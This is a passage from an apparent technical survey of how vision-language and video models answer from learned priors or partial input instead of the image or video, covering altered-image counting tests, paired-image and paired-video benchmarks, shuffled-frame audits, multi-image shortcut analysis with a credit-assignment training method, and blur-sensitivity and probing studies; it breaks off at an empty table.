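The models' average accuracy across the seven types is 17.05%. All five models scored 100% on a separate check with 66 unmodified images, but that check covered slightly different tasks. It left out the grids, whose patterns are new and so can't conflict with anything a model has memorized, and its illusion questions were about the illusion's name and well-known answer. The main illusion score includes both the original and the redrawn illusions. On the redrawn ones alone, the models averaged 23.7%, and using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%.

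Vo and colleagues report that 75.7% of all answers match the expected wrong answer, a share they call the "bias rate". The expected wrong answer makes up 94.1% of the errors on animals and 56.0% of the errors on the patterned grids. The models were right only 25.1% of the time on a yes/no version of the task, with questions such as whether a five-legged puma is "an animal with 4 legs".

The extra legs aren't too hard for a model to detect. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, scored 74.4% on the animals. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 4.8% on them. Its average over all seven types still rose to 30.7%, partly because it scored 84.7% on chess pieces.

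The background seems to trigger the remembered answer. Removing it lowered the bias rate by about 41 points, to 35.1%, but raised accuracy by only 21 points, to 38.1%. Other wrong answers became much more common, because the models often miscounted instead of giving the usual number.

These items share a weakness with VQA-CP. Every altered animal has exactly one leg too many, so a model could score 100% without the image by adding one to the usual number. The five models weren't using this rule, but a developer could train a model to use it, perhaps unintentionally. Mixing normal images with altered ones, and varying the size and direction of the change, would stop the rule from working.

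### Newer models on CounterCount

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They checked every pair by hand and kept most of the counts small. Each question in the main test has four options.

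On average, the models scored 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 people, so a single person might do somewhat worse. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, well below Gemma-4-31B's 64.6%. A benchmark with only normal pictures would have ranked Sonnet 5 above Gemma-4-31B.

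The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors matched the usual count. If the errors had been spread evenly over three wrong options, about a third would have matched it. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models mostly favour prior knowledge and aren't simply failing to count. This argument is incomplete for pictures with an added part, because a model that misses a dog's fifth leg will count four even without prior knowledge of how many legs dogs have.

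Pictures with a part removed are better evidence than pictures with a part added. A model that says "four" when three legs are visible has reported a leg that isn't there, which can't be explained by overlooking something. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for the main test, so the results may understate what the models can do. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

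### Where models follow the image

Models follow their priors more in some subjects than in others, so a single figure for how much a model relies on them would hide the variation. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces altered images in five domains. GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of the altered industrial images but only 15.1% of the counting ones. On the medical images, it was right 31.5% of the time and gave the expected but wrong answer 66.3% of the time.

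Models may hardly rely on priors when identifying colours. For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Visual CounterFact. It has 575 pairs of pictures with normal and unusual colours, such as a red and a blue strawberry, and 877 pairs with normal and reversed sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They tested three models with about seven billion parameters each. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right on 82–84% of the recoloured pictures and 82–87% of the normal ones. On sizes, their accuracy was 4 to 8 points lower for the reversed pictures. Many of the colour errors were similar colours, such as gold for orange.

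The same models made the opposite mistake when asked about strawberries in general. Asked "What color are most strawberries?" and shown a blue one, they often answered "blue", though they should have ignored the picture. Accuracy on such questions was 84–87% with normal colours and only 38–47% with altered ones. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) has since used the recoloured pictures to study how models internally handle conflicts between a picture and prior knowledge.

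These results are compatible with those of Vo and colleagues if performance depends on how visible the change is. An unusual colour covers the whole object, while a fourth stripe or a fifth leg is a small detail in an otherwise familiar picture. The objects in Visual CounterFact were also on white backgrounds, and removing the background helped in the counting tests. Nobody has shown which difference matters more, because the two studies used different models as well as different images.

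### Two photographs and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) avoids strange images by returning to pairs of real photographs. It uses similar photographs whose captions two image-matching models had confused. ChatGPT wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and people checked the answers. Each group has two photographs and two questions, which makes four items, and each question has two possible answers. A model earns a point for "question accuracy" if it answers a question correctly for both photographs, and for "group accuracy" if it gets all four items right. Random guessing scores 25% on question accuracy and 6.3% on group accuracy.

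A text-only GPT-3.5 didn't beat chance on group accuracy, even after training on half of the benchmark. The same kind of training had raised its scores well above chance on six earlier benchmarks.

The pairs can also be used to calculate how often a model ignores the difference between the photographs and gives the same answer for both, which makes exactly one answer right. If the model always picks one of the two possible answers, this happens on a share 2(a − q) of the questions, where a is its accuracy on single items and q is its question accuracy. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores.

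| | Single items | Question accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer to both photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |

A model can repeat its answer across images by accident. If it made independent errors on 13.9% of items, which is o3's error rate, it would repeat itself on 24% of questions and have a group accuracy of 55%. Those are almost exactly o3's figures, so o3 doesn't necessarily ignore images just because its group accuracy is 37 points below people's. But LLaVA-1.5 repeated itself on 59% of questions, compared with the 43% expected from independent errors.

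Even models that give the same answer for both photographs usually respond to the images to some degree. The designers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers and moved the threshold for choosing between them until the model answered differently for each photograph. GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Forcing different answers raises chance accuracy from 25% to 50%, which explains part of the increase. The rest suggests that the images shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not enough to overcome the model's preference for an answer such as "yes".

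### New questions about the same images

The opposite design keeps the image and changes the question. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Gemini based three of them on the original question or on smaller questions about what is visible, and the hardest on the image alone. All eleven models did worse on the hardest questions than on the original ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%.

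To check that the new questions need the image, Singla and colleagues removed it for six open models, whose accuracy fell to 1–9%. The questions have no answer options, so guessing helps little. This is good evidence that those models couldn't answer from the text, though the researchers didn't run the check on the stronger commercial models.

Without the images, the six models scored only 5–9% on the original questions too, so the text alone gave them little help with those questions. This also weakens Singla and colleagues' main argument, that models score lower on the new questions because they rely on text. The new questions are probably harder mainly because they require more careful looking or more reasoning. Some were also hard for Gemini, which wrote them. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of its answers for the hardest version.

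Singla and colleagues then tried to reduce reliance on priors through reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns to favour those that earn more reward than the group's average. They rewarded correct answers in the right format. For each version of the questions, they trained a separate add-on to Qwen3.5-4B, leaving the model's vision encoder unchanged. On 100 held-out images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points, including from 21.5% to 39.3% on the hardest version. On questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

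The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain on the held-out images may come from the model learning the format, but the improvement on other sources makes it less likely that this is all the model learned. The model may still rely on priors as much as before, since higher accuracy with the image could also come from reasoning better about what it already sees. A more direct check would be to test the model on pairs of normal and altered images, both before and after training.

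### Whether a strong prior excuses the error

One objection to altered images is that they show things that almost never occur. A model that assumes dogs have four legs will nearly always be right, and if its vision is imperfect, following that prior can be the best policy. Suppose that one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and that the model mistakes four legs for five once in 100 photographs. In those 10,000 photographs, about 100 normal dogs will seem to have five legs and only one dog will really have them, so the model should answer "four" even when it seems to see five.

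The usual reply to this objection is that the correct answer is clearly visible. People recognise these images as unusual and count correctly within seconds, so a model with good vision should have little need to rely on what it expects to see. The objection therefore explains the errors only if the model sees poorly.

A further test is to tell the model that the images may be unusual. If a model gives the expected answer because most images are normal, this warning should change many of its answers. Alzahrani and colleagues warned their models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to just 53.8%. Vo and colleagues gained 1.9 points by telling models not to assume anything from prior knowledge.

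A stronger hint had mixed results. Vo and colleagues showed models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then said that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Most of its answers were now wrong in some other way, so poor use of the visual evidence must be part of the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose more, from 9.5% to 60.8%, but this doesn't show that it was counting, because 68 of the 91 animals have five legs, so always answering "five" would score 75%.

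Unusual cases can also be important out of proportion to their frequency. In medicine or industrial inspection, they may be what the user is looking for, but errors on them barely change an ordinary benchmark score.

Altered images also have practical problems. Image generators have priors too, and when Vo and colleagues requested an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also reports that unambiguous altered images are hard to generate. Editing may leave traces that make a picture harder to read, so that study passes its normal images through the same image generator as the altered ones. People score highly on CounterCount, which suggests that its pictures are clear enough, at least to people.

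### What changing the image proves

A model given an altered image still has its usual input, and its answer shows whether it relied on the image or on its prior. Removing the image can't show whether a model relies on its prior when the image is present.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of normal and altered images from the set by Vo and colleagues. The model answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the altered ones. For 131 of those 138 normal images (95%), it gave the same answer to the altered version, where the correct count was different. On a benchmark with only the normal images, the model would have seemed to count correctly in all 138 cases, although in most of them its answer didn't depend on the number of legs, stripes or pieces in the picture.

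A model that fails on an altered image may still have used the image to recognise the animal or logo, which it must do before it can recall the usual number. The failure also doesn't show whether the model missed the altered detail or detected it and answered from prior knowledge anyway. In a different small model, Vo and colleagues could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy using the vision encoder's output, even though the full model almost always answered "four".

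## Tests with part of the input: one frame, shuffled video, one image of several

A question can require a video and still not test what its benchmark claims to test. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Video-MME question about the speed displayed on a car's dashboard. A model needs the video to answer it, so the question passes a blind test. But any frame that shows the dashboard is enough, without the frames before or after it. Another Video-MME question, about the order in which a video introduces five craft projects, can't be answered from a single frame.

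A blind test removes the whole input, so it can't show which part of the input a question needs. To find that out, researchers show a model one frame of a video, the frames in random order, or one image out of several.

### One frame and reversed video

Song and colleagues trace these tests to Buch and colleagues, who in 2022 answered many questions from existing video benchmarks with one selected frame. Lei and colleagues then found that a single-frame model could outperform multi-frame models on popular datasets.

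In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested MVBench, a set of 20 tasks designed to require reasoning about a whole video. GPT-4o scored 47.8% with one random frame and 49.1% with the video. The scores were close partly because of the answer options. When a question asked how the scene changed, the wrong options included places that never appeared in the video, so a model only had to recognise the places that did. In the researchers' replacement, TVBench, the options for such questions use only the two scenes that appear, so the model has to know which came first. The table shows the scores of Tarsier-34B, the best video model on TVBench at the time.

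| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Question only | 35.7% | 34.4% |
| One random frame | 45.1% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| Reversed video | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| Normal video | 67.6% | 55.5% |

The reversed videos are the most informative part of this experiment. A model that relies on the order of events should score at chance on shuffled videos, which remove that order, and below chance on reversed ones, which point to the wrong answer. On TVBench's questions about the direction of movement, where chance is 25%, Tarsier-34B scored 48.3% on normal videos and 4.3% on reversed ones. A model that could not process the reversed videos would have scored about 25%, so Tarsier-34B must have been using the order. On MVBench, its score was the same on normal and reversed videos.

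People scored 94.8% on TVBench, but many models scored close to chance even with normal videos. Shuffling the frames reveals little about these models because their accuracy can hardly fall any lower.

### The five levels of the Video-Index audit

Song and colleagues published the largest audit of this kind in October 2026. They found 605 video benchmarks from the past five years and tested 115 of them, all multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They sampled up to 300 questions from each benchmark and attacked them at five levels, each giving the attackers more of the item than the last. A benchmark counts as broken at the first level where the best attacker comes within five points of the reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered the same questions from 32 frames in order.

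| Level | What the attackers get in addition | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options | 17 |
| Text | The question | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions in the benchmark, with answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | | 38 |

The first three levels involve no visual input, and 35 of the 115 benchmarks break there.

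One attacker always picks the most common answer position, and another, Claude Opus 5, reads the options without the question. On ExAct, a benchmark about judging physical skills, Opus 5 got 240 of 300 questions right this way. In one of those questions, five options comment on a basketball shot. Four refer to "the player" and include a reason for the advice, while the correct one refers to "the participant" and includes no reason.

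A benchmark can also break at this level because it is too hard. If the reference model scores within five points of chance, random guessing comes close enough to that score to count as a break. Song and colleagues note that these breaks are especially common where the reference model scores near chance, so some of the 17 benchmarks may have no useful pattern in their options.

In the ordinary blind test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 5 were given only the question text. One question from MMR-V asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of its eleven options are generic phrases about technology, ratings or the workplace, and the other names an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Both models correctly chose the episode. On four benchmarks, the better of the two models outscored the reference model that had the video.

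Some attackers can look up the answers to other questions in the same benchmark. The simplest one finds the most similar earlier question and copies its answer if the two questions are nearly identical. In TimeScope, one item with a one-hour video and another with a three-minute video both ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. The six options and the answer are also the same, so this attacker can answer whichever item comes second by copying the first answer.

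Only five benchmarks fail at this level, but repetition is far more common. In 63 of the 115 benchmarks, at least half of the questions are near-duplicates. By a measure of diversity that covers both videos and questions, a sample of 200 items typically has as much variety as about 32 entirely different ones. A score on such a benchmark is less precise than the number of questions suggests, because a model that gets one item wrong will probably get its near-copies wrong too.

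Testing with a single frame, the classic method from 2022, now exposes few benchmarks that the earlier levels missed. The single-frame score was within five points of the reference score on 8 of 78 benchmarks and typically only 3.3 points above the blind score. In the caption test, a small model described each of the 32 frames without seeing the question, and Opus 5 answered from the descriptions. Its score was within five points of the reference on 23 benchmarks and above it on 9, which is possible because Opus 5 is a different and perhaps stronger model than the reference.

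Captions therefore account for most of the 27 breaks at this level. A correct answer from captions is a weaker sign of a flaw than one from a single frame, because 32 descriptions still contain much of what happened in the video. In one NExT-QA item, the question is why a blade stopped moving, and the options mention a baby, a lady, a girl, a man and a flat battery. The captions describe a man with a small drone and no other people, and Opus 5 correctly answered that the man stopped it. When it saw only one frame, it chose the battery. The captions gave it visual evidence from several moments, but no view of the blade stopping.

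On the 51 benchmarks that reached this level and had complete results, models given shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of their accuracy with the normal video. When they saw only one continuous tenth of the video, they kept 78%.

These percentages, like the mirage score, include what a model would get by guessing. On TVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 47.6% to 36.1% when Cores and colleagues shuffled the frames. It kept 76% of its accuracy but only 2.8 of its 14.3 points above chance, so most of its performance above chance depended on frame order. Subtracting chance makes less difference at the median. A model that falls from 60% to 57.6% on four-option questions keeps 96% of its accuracy and 93% of its margin over chance.

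A bigger qualification is that most of the 51 benchmarks don't claim to test temporal reasoning, though the papers behind 15 of the audited benchmarks do. Accuracy on six of those 15 stayed above 90% of its original level under shuffling, which is a serious problem. But seven of the 15 passed the first four levels, and shuffling reduced accuracy by at least a quarter on six of those seven. Evidently, designers can test order if they set out to do so and remove the easier shortcuts.

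*TempCore* (2025) measures how much a model's answers depend on which frames it sees. By its measure, the choice of frames matters for about 6% of the items in MVBench and 30% of those in Video-MME. The paper concludes that the other items are still valid, because recognising what things look like is also an important ability, but that benchmarks should report temporal performance separately.

### Why newer benchmarks break earlier

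Of the benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% break before the attackers get any visual input, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. One might expect the reverse, because designers of the older benchmarks could only check their questions against weaker models.

Five of 26 older benchmarks break, compared with 30 of 89 newer ones, but with so few older ones the difference could well be chance. The breakdown by level is more convincing. Similar shares of both groups break on the options alone (4 older and 13 newer), but only 1 older benchmark breaks on the question text or the other items, compared with 17 newer ones. The reference scores far above chance on most of the benchmarks that break on question text, so difficulty doesn't explain the result.

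Song and colleagues suggest that the cause is the use of language models to write or polish questions and answers. This can put enough information in the text to identify the answer, and can leave repeated patterns in the options. They did not test this by comparing benchmarks written by people and by models. Kulgod and colleagues, however, found strong cues of this kind in the wrong options that Gemini wrote for their driving questions. ChatGPT helped to write 11 of MVBench's 20 tasks, and Cores and colleagues found that its wrong options included impossible actions such as "removing something into something".

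### Sorting questions by what they need

An audit of a whole benchmark doesn't show which questions are at fault. Feng, Lai and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in seven video benchmarks. They classed a question as answerable from text if both models got it right without the video. They classed it as "semantic", meaning that it needs the frames but not their order, if both models got it right with the frames in order and again after two shuffles. They classed it as temporal if either model got it right with the frames in order but wrong after shuffling.

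| Benchmark | Text | Semantic | Temporal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| EgoSchema | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| Video-MME | 31.1% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| LVBench | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

The temporal shares are low, but probably still too high. The text and semantic labels require both models to be right, while the temporal label only requires one model to guess right and then wrong. If both models guessed at random among four options each time, at least a quarter of the questions would be labeled temporal. This may explain why LVBench has both the most temporal questions and the most questions that the models couldn't answer.

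Sorting the questions by type can change how we interpret a comparison between two models. On EgoSchema's 500 questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%, a lead of 20 questions. Seventeen of those 20 came from the questions answerable from text alone. Feng, Lai and colleagues also report that Qwen2-VL-7B was behind on the temporal questions, at 37.8% to 46.7%. There are only 45 temporal questions, so this gap is four questions and means little.

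In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) applied six tests to 14 benchmarks. One was the blind test. Four others replaced the video with a transcript of its sound, with captions, with its middle frame or with its frames in shuffled order. In the sixth, a program matched individual frames to the text with no information about time. Three models took each test, and a question counted as having a shortcut if all three got it right on the same test. By this rule, 54% of the questions had a shortcut.

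They also report that an average of 92.7% of questions are solvable if only one model has to be correct. That figure is nearly meaningless, because three models and six tests give each question 18 attempts, and random guessing among four options would succeed at least once on more than 99% of questions. Requiring all three models to agree reduces the share expected from independent guessing to about 9%, so luck can't explain most of the 54%. However, models that favour the same flawed reasoning will agree more often than independent guessers.

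Shuffling identified more shortcuts than any other test. Lim and colleagues checked by hand the 1,758 questions that only shuffling had identified, decided that 804 of them (46%) did require temporal context, and put those back. One of the restored questions asks what a baseball umpire did after the second ball, and the answer is that he got down on one knee.

A model can get such a question right from shuffled frames in at least two ways. It may work out the order from the pictures themselves, as a person can with photographs of a cake before and after someone cuts it, and then the question does test temporal understanding. Or only one of the options may describe something that happens in the video, so the model only has to recognise, for example, a kneeling umpire. The options then make order unnecessary even though the question asks about it, and restoring the question would be a mistake.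 A person who reads only the question could easily miss the difference.

### Pairs of nearly identical videos

An alternative to damaging a video is to pair it with another that looks almost the same but has a different answer. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al., 2025) uses this design to test whether models understand physical events. The benchmark's 55,000 items include robot interactions and scenes from studies of how people understand physics, according to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). Both videos in a pair come with the same question, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

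A model that relies only on the question, or on anything the two videos share, gives the same answer twice and scores zero on that pair. Random guessing scores 25%, the best open model scored 40.2%, and people scored 92.9%.

Requiring correct answers for both videos in a pair gives the model a lower score than an ordinary benchmark would. A model that is right on both videos in 40.2% of pairs, and on exactly one in all the others, would score 70.1% if each video were scored separately. The extra 30 points would come entirely from pairs in which it failed to tell the two videos apart. As with NaturalBench's paired photographs, the model may sometimes have given both videos the same answer by accident.

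Unlike shuffled videos, both videos in a pair are normal input, so the model shouldn't respond to them oddly. Pairs don't prove that the model understands the physics, since the two videos must differ visibly and a model could learn to detect that difference directly.

Song and colleagues describe a question about a video of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis, played backwards. The question asks which transformation is taking place. Nine open models and Opus 5, given a fixed set of frames in the order they appear in the video, all answered that the insect turns into a butterfly. Three stronger systems that could use tools to inspect the video, including Opus 5, answered correctly. The video contained all the frames needed, but the wrong answers seem to have followed the usual order of events instead of the order on screen.

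### One image out of several

Questions about several images have the same weakness as questions about video. They are meant to test whether a model can compare images or combine evidence from them, but one image is sometimes enough. For example, if a statement says that two photographs both show a dog, a single photograph without a dog proves it false. A blind test won't reveal this weakness, because the model still needs one image.

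*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks. It first removed 545 items that four open models all answered correctly from one image in every rotation of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then judged each remaining item separately, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough for 21.2% of the items and the question alone for another 3.0%, for a total of 24.2%. The total was 55.8% in MaRVL, which asks whether a statement about a pair of images is true. In a sample, 82.6% of human reviewers' answers agreed with the verdicts, which is about the rate at which reviewers agreed with each other, so the labels are fairly good but far from certain.

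To see whether models could really exploit these items, Cho and colleagues tested 23 open models with some of the images replaced by plain gray. They define the recovery ratio as

ρ = (A_one − A_text) / (A_all − A_text),

where A_text is accuracy with every image hidden, A_all is accuracy with every image visible, and A_one is the average accuracy with a single image visible. The ratio is the share of the images' total benefit that one image provides. Since it compares two differences, chance accuracy cancels out, which makes it easier to interpret than the mirage score.

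The median ratio was 0.78 on items that the audit had removed as answerable from one image or the question, and 0.18 on items that it had kept. For a model that scores 40% from the text and 60% with all the images, these ratios correspond to average scores of 55.6% and 43.6% with one image. Some contrast is expected because the audit sorted the items by this property. But the audit's verdicts came from two proprietary models, and all 23 other models also recovered more of the gain from images on the removed items. The contrast remained when the researchers used unrelated pictures instead of gray to hide images, with ratios of 0.65 and 0.14.

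The ratio describes what models can do with one image. Cho and colleagues also studied what models do with all the images, by looking at wrong answers on the items that need several. They recorded the answers a model gave when it saw each image alone, then checked whether its wrong answer with all the images matched one of these. For three models, between 75% and 85% of wrong answers did, compared with 46–53% expected if the wrong option were picked at random.

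A model might repeat a wrong answer because it prefers the option's wording, so the researchers excluded wrong answers that the model also gave from the text alone. The remaining wrong answers still matched 66–69% of the time, against 46–52% expected by chance. This is good evidence that single images make models more likely to give particular wrong answers. It doesn't show that a model used only one image, because a model that compares two images and misreads one could give the same answer.

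### Rewarding only the final answer

Training may make this habit hard to lose. Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, the method that Singla and colleagues used, a response with reward r in a group of responses to the same question gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

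and training makes every token in it more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a model writes four responses and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both correct responses get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them equally, even if one compared all the images and the other used only the first. On an item that can be answered from one image, the shortcut is always right, so training gives no incentive to compare the images. Even on an item that needs several images, a shortcut that happens to give the right answer gets the full reward.

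The remedy that Cho and colleagues propose, cross-image credit assignment or CICA, keeps the same reward but divides it unequally among the tokens. For each token the model wrote, it computes

σ = log p(token | all images) − log p(token | best single image),

where the best single image is the one that makes the token most likely. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with all the images and 0.6 with just one of them, σ is zero, and one image explains it. If the best single image gives only 0.3, σ is log 2, or about 0.69. Tokens with a high σ get more of the credit when the answer is right and more of the blame when it is wrong. The weights average one, so the total size of the update doesn't change.

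Cho and colleagues built ASTERISM, a benchmark of about 18,700 items that need more than one image. They also trained three models on 49,000 other multi-image questions, using CICA and five existing methods. The table shows the models' scores on ASTERISM.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 58.7 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Best of four other methods | 43.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 |
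| CICA | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.6 |

CICA gained 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than twice as much as any other method on each model. GRPO's small gains fit the idea that it rewards the shortcut, but they could have other causes, such as questions that were too easy or too hard to learn from.

A control experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers shuffled the values of σ among the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.3, slightly below GRPO, so unequal weights don't help unless they follow the images. CICA's advantage over GRPO was also about five points larger when the model saw all the images than when it saw one. If CICA had only made the model better at reading single images, the advantage should have been similar in both conditions. After CICA, some wrong answers still repeated a one-image answer, but their share was up to 7.7 points lower than after GRPO.

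All three models are small, and nobody has shown that CICA would help the strongest ones, which still have room to improve. The best proprietary model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.9% on 400 of the hardest ASTERISM items, which the researchers checked by hand.

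## Blurred evidence and the model's internal states

A wrong answer to an altered image doesn't show whether the model missed the change or detected it but still answered from prior knowledge. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal states. This requires open models, and most of those studied have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

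### Blurring what the question asks about

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much six open models depend on the part of an image that a question is about. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", software picks out the word "spoon", looks for a matching region in the picture and blurs it heavily. Zhang then compares the model's probabilities for its next token before and after the blur. If P(t) is the probability of token t with the clear image and P′(t) its probability with the blurred one, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

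Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / P′(t)),

summed over the likely tokens. (The index has no connection with VSI-Bench, the video benchmark.) It is zero if the blur changes nothing, and Zhang counts a question as insensitive if the index is below 0.05. That threshold still allows some movement. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, the index is 0.04. If it falls from 55% to 45%, which changes the answer, the index is only 0.02.

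Besides POPE, Zhang used MMVP, which has pairs of similar photographs, and HallusionBench, which includes charts and illusions. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 40% and 97% of questions were insensitive. As a control, Zhang blurred the whole image for 200 questions given to Qwen3-VL-8B. Only 6% were insensitive, compared with 41.5% when the blur covered just the relevant region. The model was therefore responding to the images in general, but often not to the region the software had selected.

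Some of this insensitivity is probably harmless. About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that isn't in the photograph. The software found a region to blur for more than 97% of POPE's questions, so for many of the absent objects it must have blurred something else. The correct answer to those questions is "no" with or without the blur, so the output should hardly change. When the object is present, the model may still recognise it from its surroundings or its blurred outline.

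Qwen2.5-VL-7B endlessly repeated a meaningless token on 333 of the 500 POPE questions. Zhang excluded these replies when calculating accuracy but kept the questions in the model's sensitivity figures, which may therefore be a poor measure of its vision.

Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to similarities in how the models' vision encoders were trained. All six models received the same blurred images, so another explanation is that the blurred region didn't matter for those questions.

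Low sensitivity isn't a reliable sign of a wrong answer either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 10.5% in the fifth of questions with the lowest index and zero in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, it was 15% in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest.

### What a probe can show

Zhang used probes to find out whether the vision encoders had registered the blur. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a model's input from the model's internal vectors. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the vector that one layer produces for each, and trains the probe on the saved vectors without changing the model. If the probe then does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information about the property.

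Zhang used probes to distinguish blurred images from clear ones, testing them on 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive. The probes were 72–79% accurate, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answers changed on only two to nine of the same images (2–11%). Zhang subtracts this percentage from the probes' accuracy and describes the gap of 66 to 71 points as a failure to pass information from the encoder to the output.

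The subtraction exaggerates the gap. An encoder with no information about the blur would still give the probe 50% accuracy, so the gap would be 50 points if the answers never changed. Zhang also chose the 83 images because one model's output barely changed on them, so few answers were likely to change.

A more basic problem is that the probes detect blur, not the evidence the question asks about. A model could detect that part of a photograph is out of focus and rightly keep its answer, as a person would. The experiment shows that the encoders received some information that didn't change the answers, but not that it should have changed them.

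Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), also notes that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models internally, notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later steps. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on random labels as well. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects the probe's ability to memorise more than the information in the model.

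### Answers that survive every level of blur

Zhou and colleagues also blurred whole images from twelve benchmarks at seven levels, the strongest of which made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. They tested the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and a 7B version of LLaVA. An answer counted as unchanged only if it matched the model's original answer at every level. A model that guessed independently between two options would pass this test once in 128 tries, but a model with a fixed default answer could pass every time.

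Averaged over the benchmarks, 32.2% of answers from the smaller Qwen model, 28.7% from the larger one and 48.1% from LLaVA never changed. Checking only the strongest blur would have given higher figures (49.2%, 45.2% and 57.6%), because some answers changed and later changed back.

On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives credit to answers that don't depend on the removed detail.

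But a model that does look for the object could produce the same pattern. If it answers "no" whenever it can't find the object, more blur turns its "yes" answers into "no" and leaves its original "no" answers unchanged. Overall accuracy then falls towards 50%, while about half of the answers never change and are as accurate as they were with clear images. Reporting how many of the unchanged answers were "no" would show whether this happened.

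An answer that stays the same is as correct at the strongest blur as it was on the clear image, so the 93.3% accuracy of unchanged answers does not measure how well the model handles blur.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models with grayscale images and with no image. The table shows accuracy over all 42,078 questions.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
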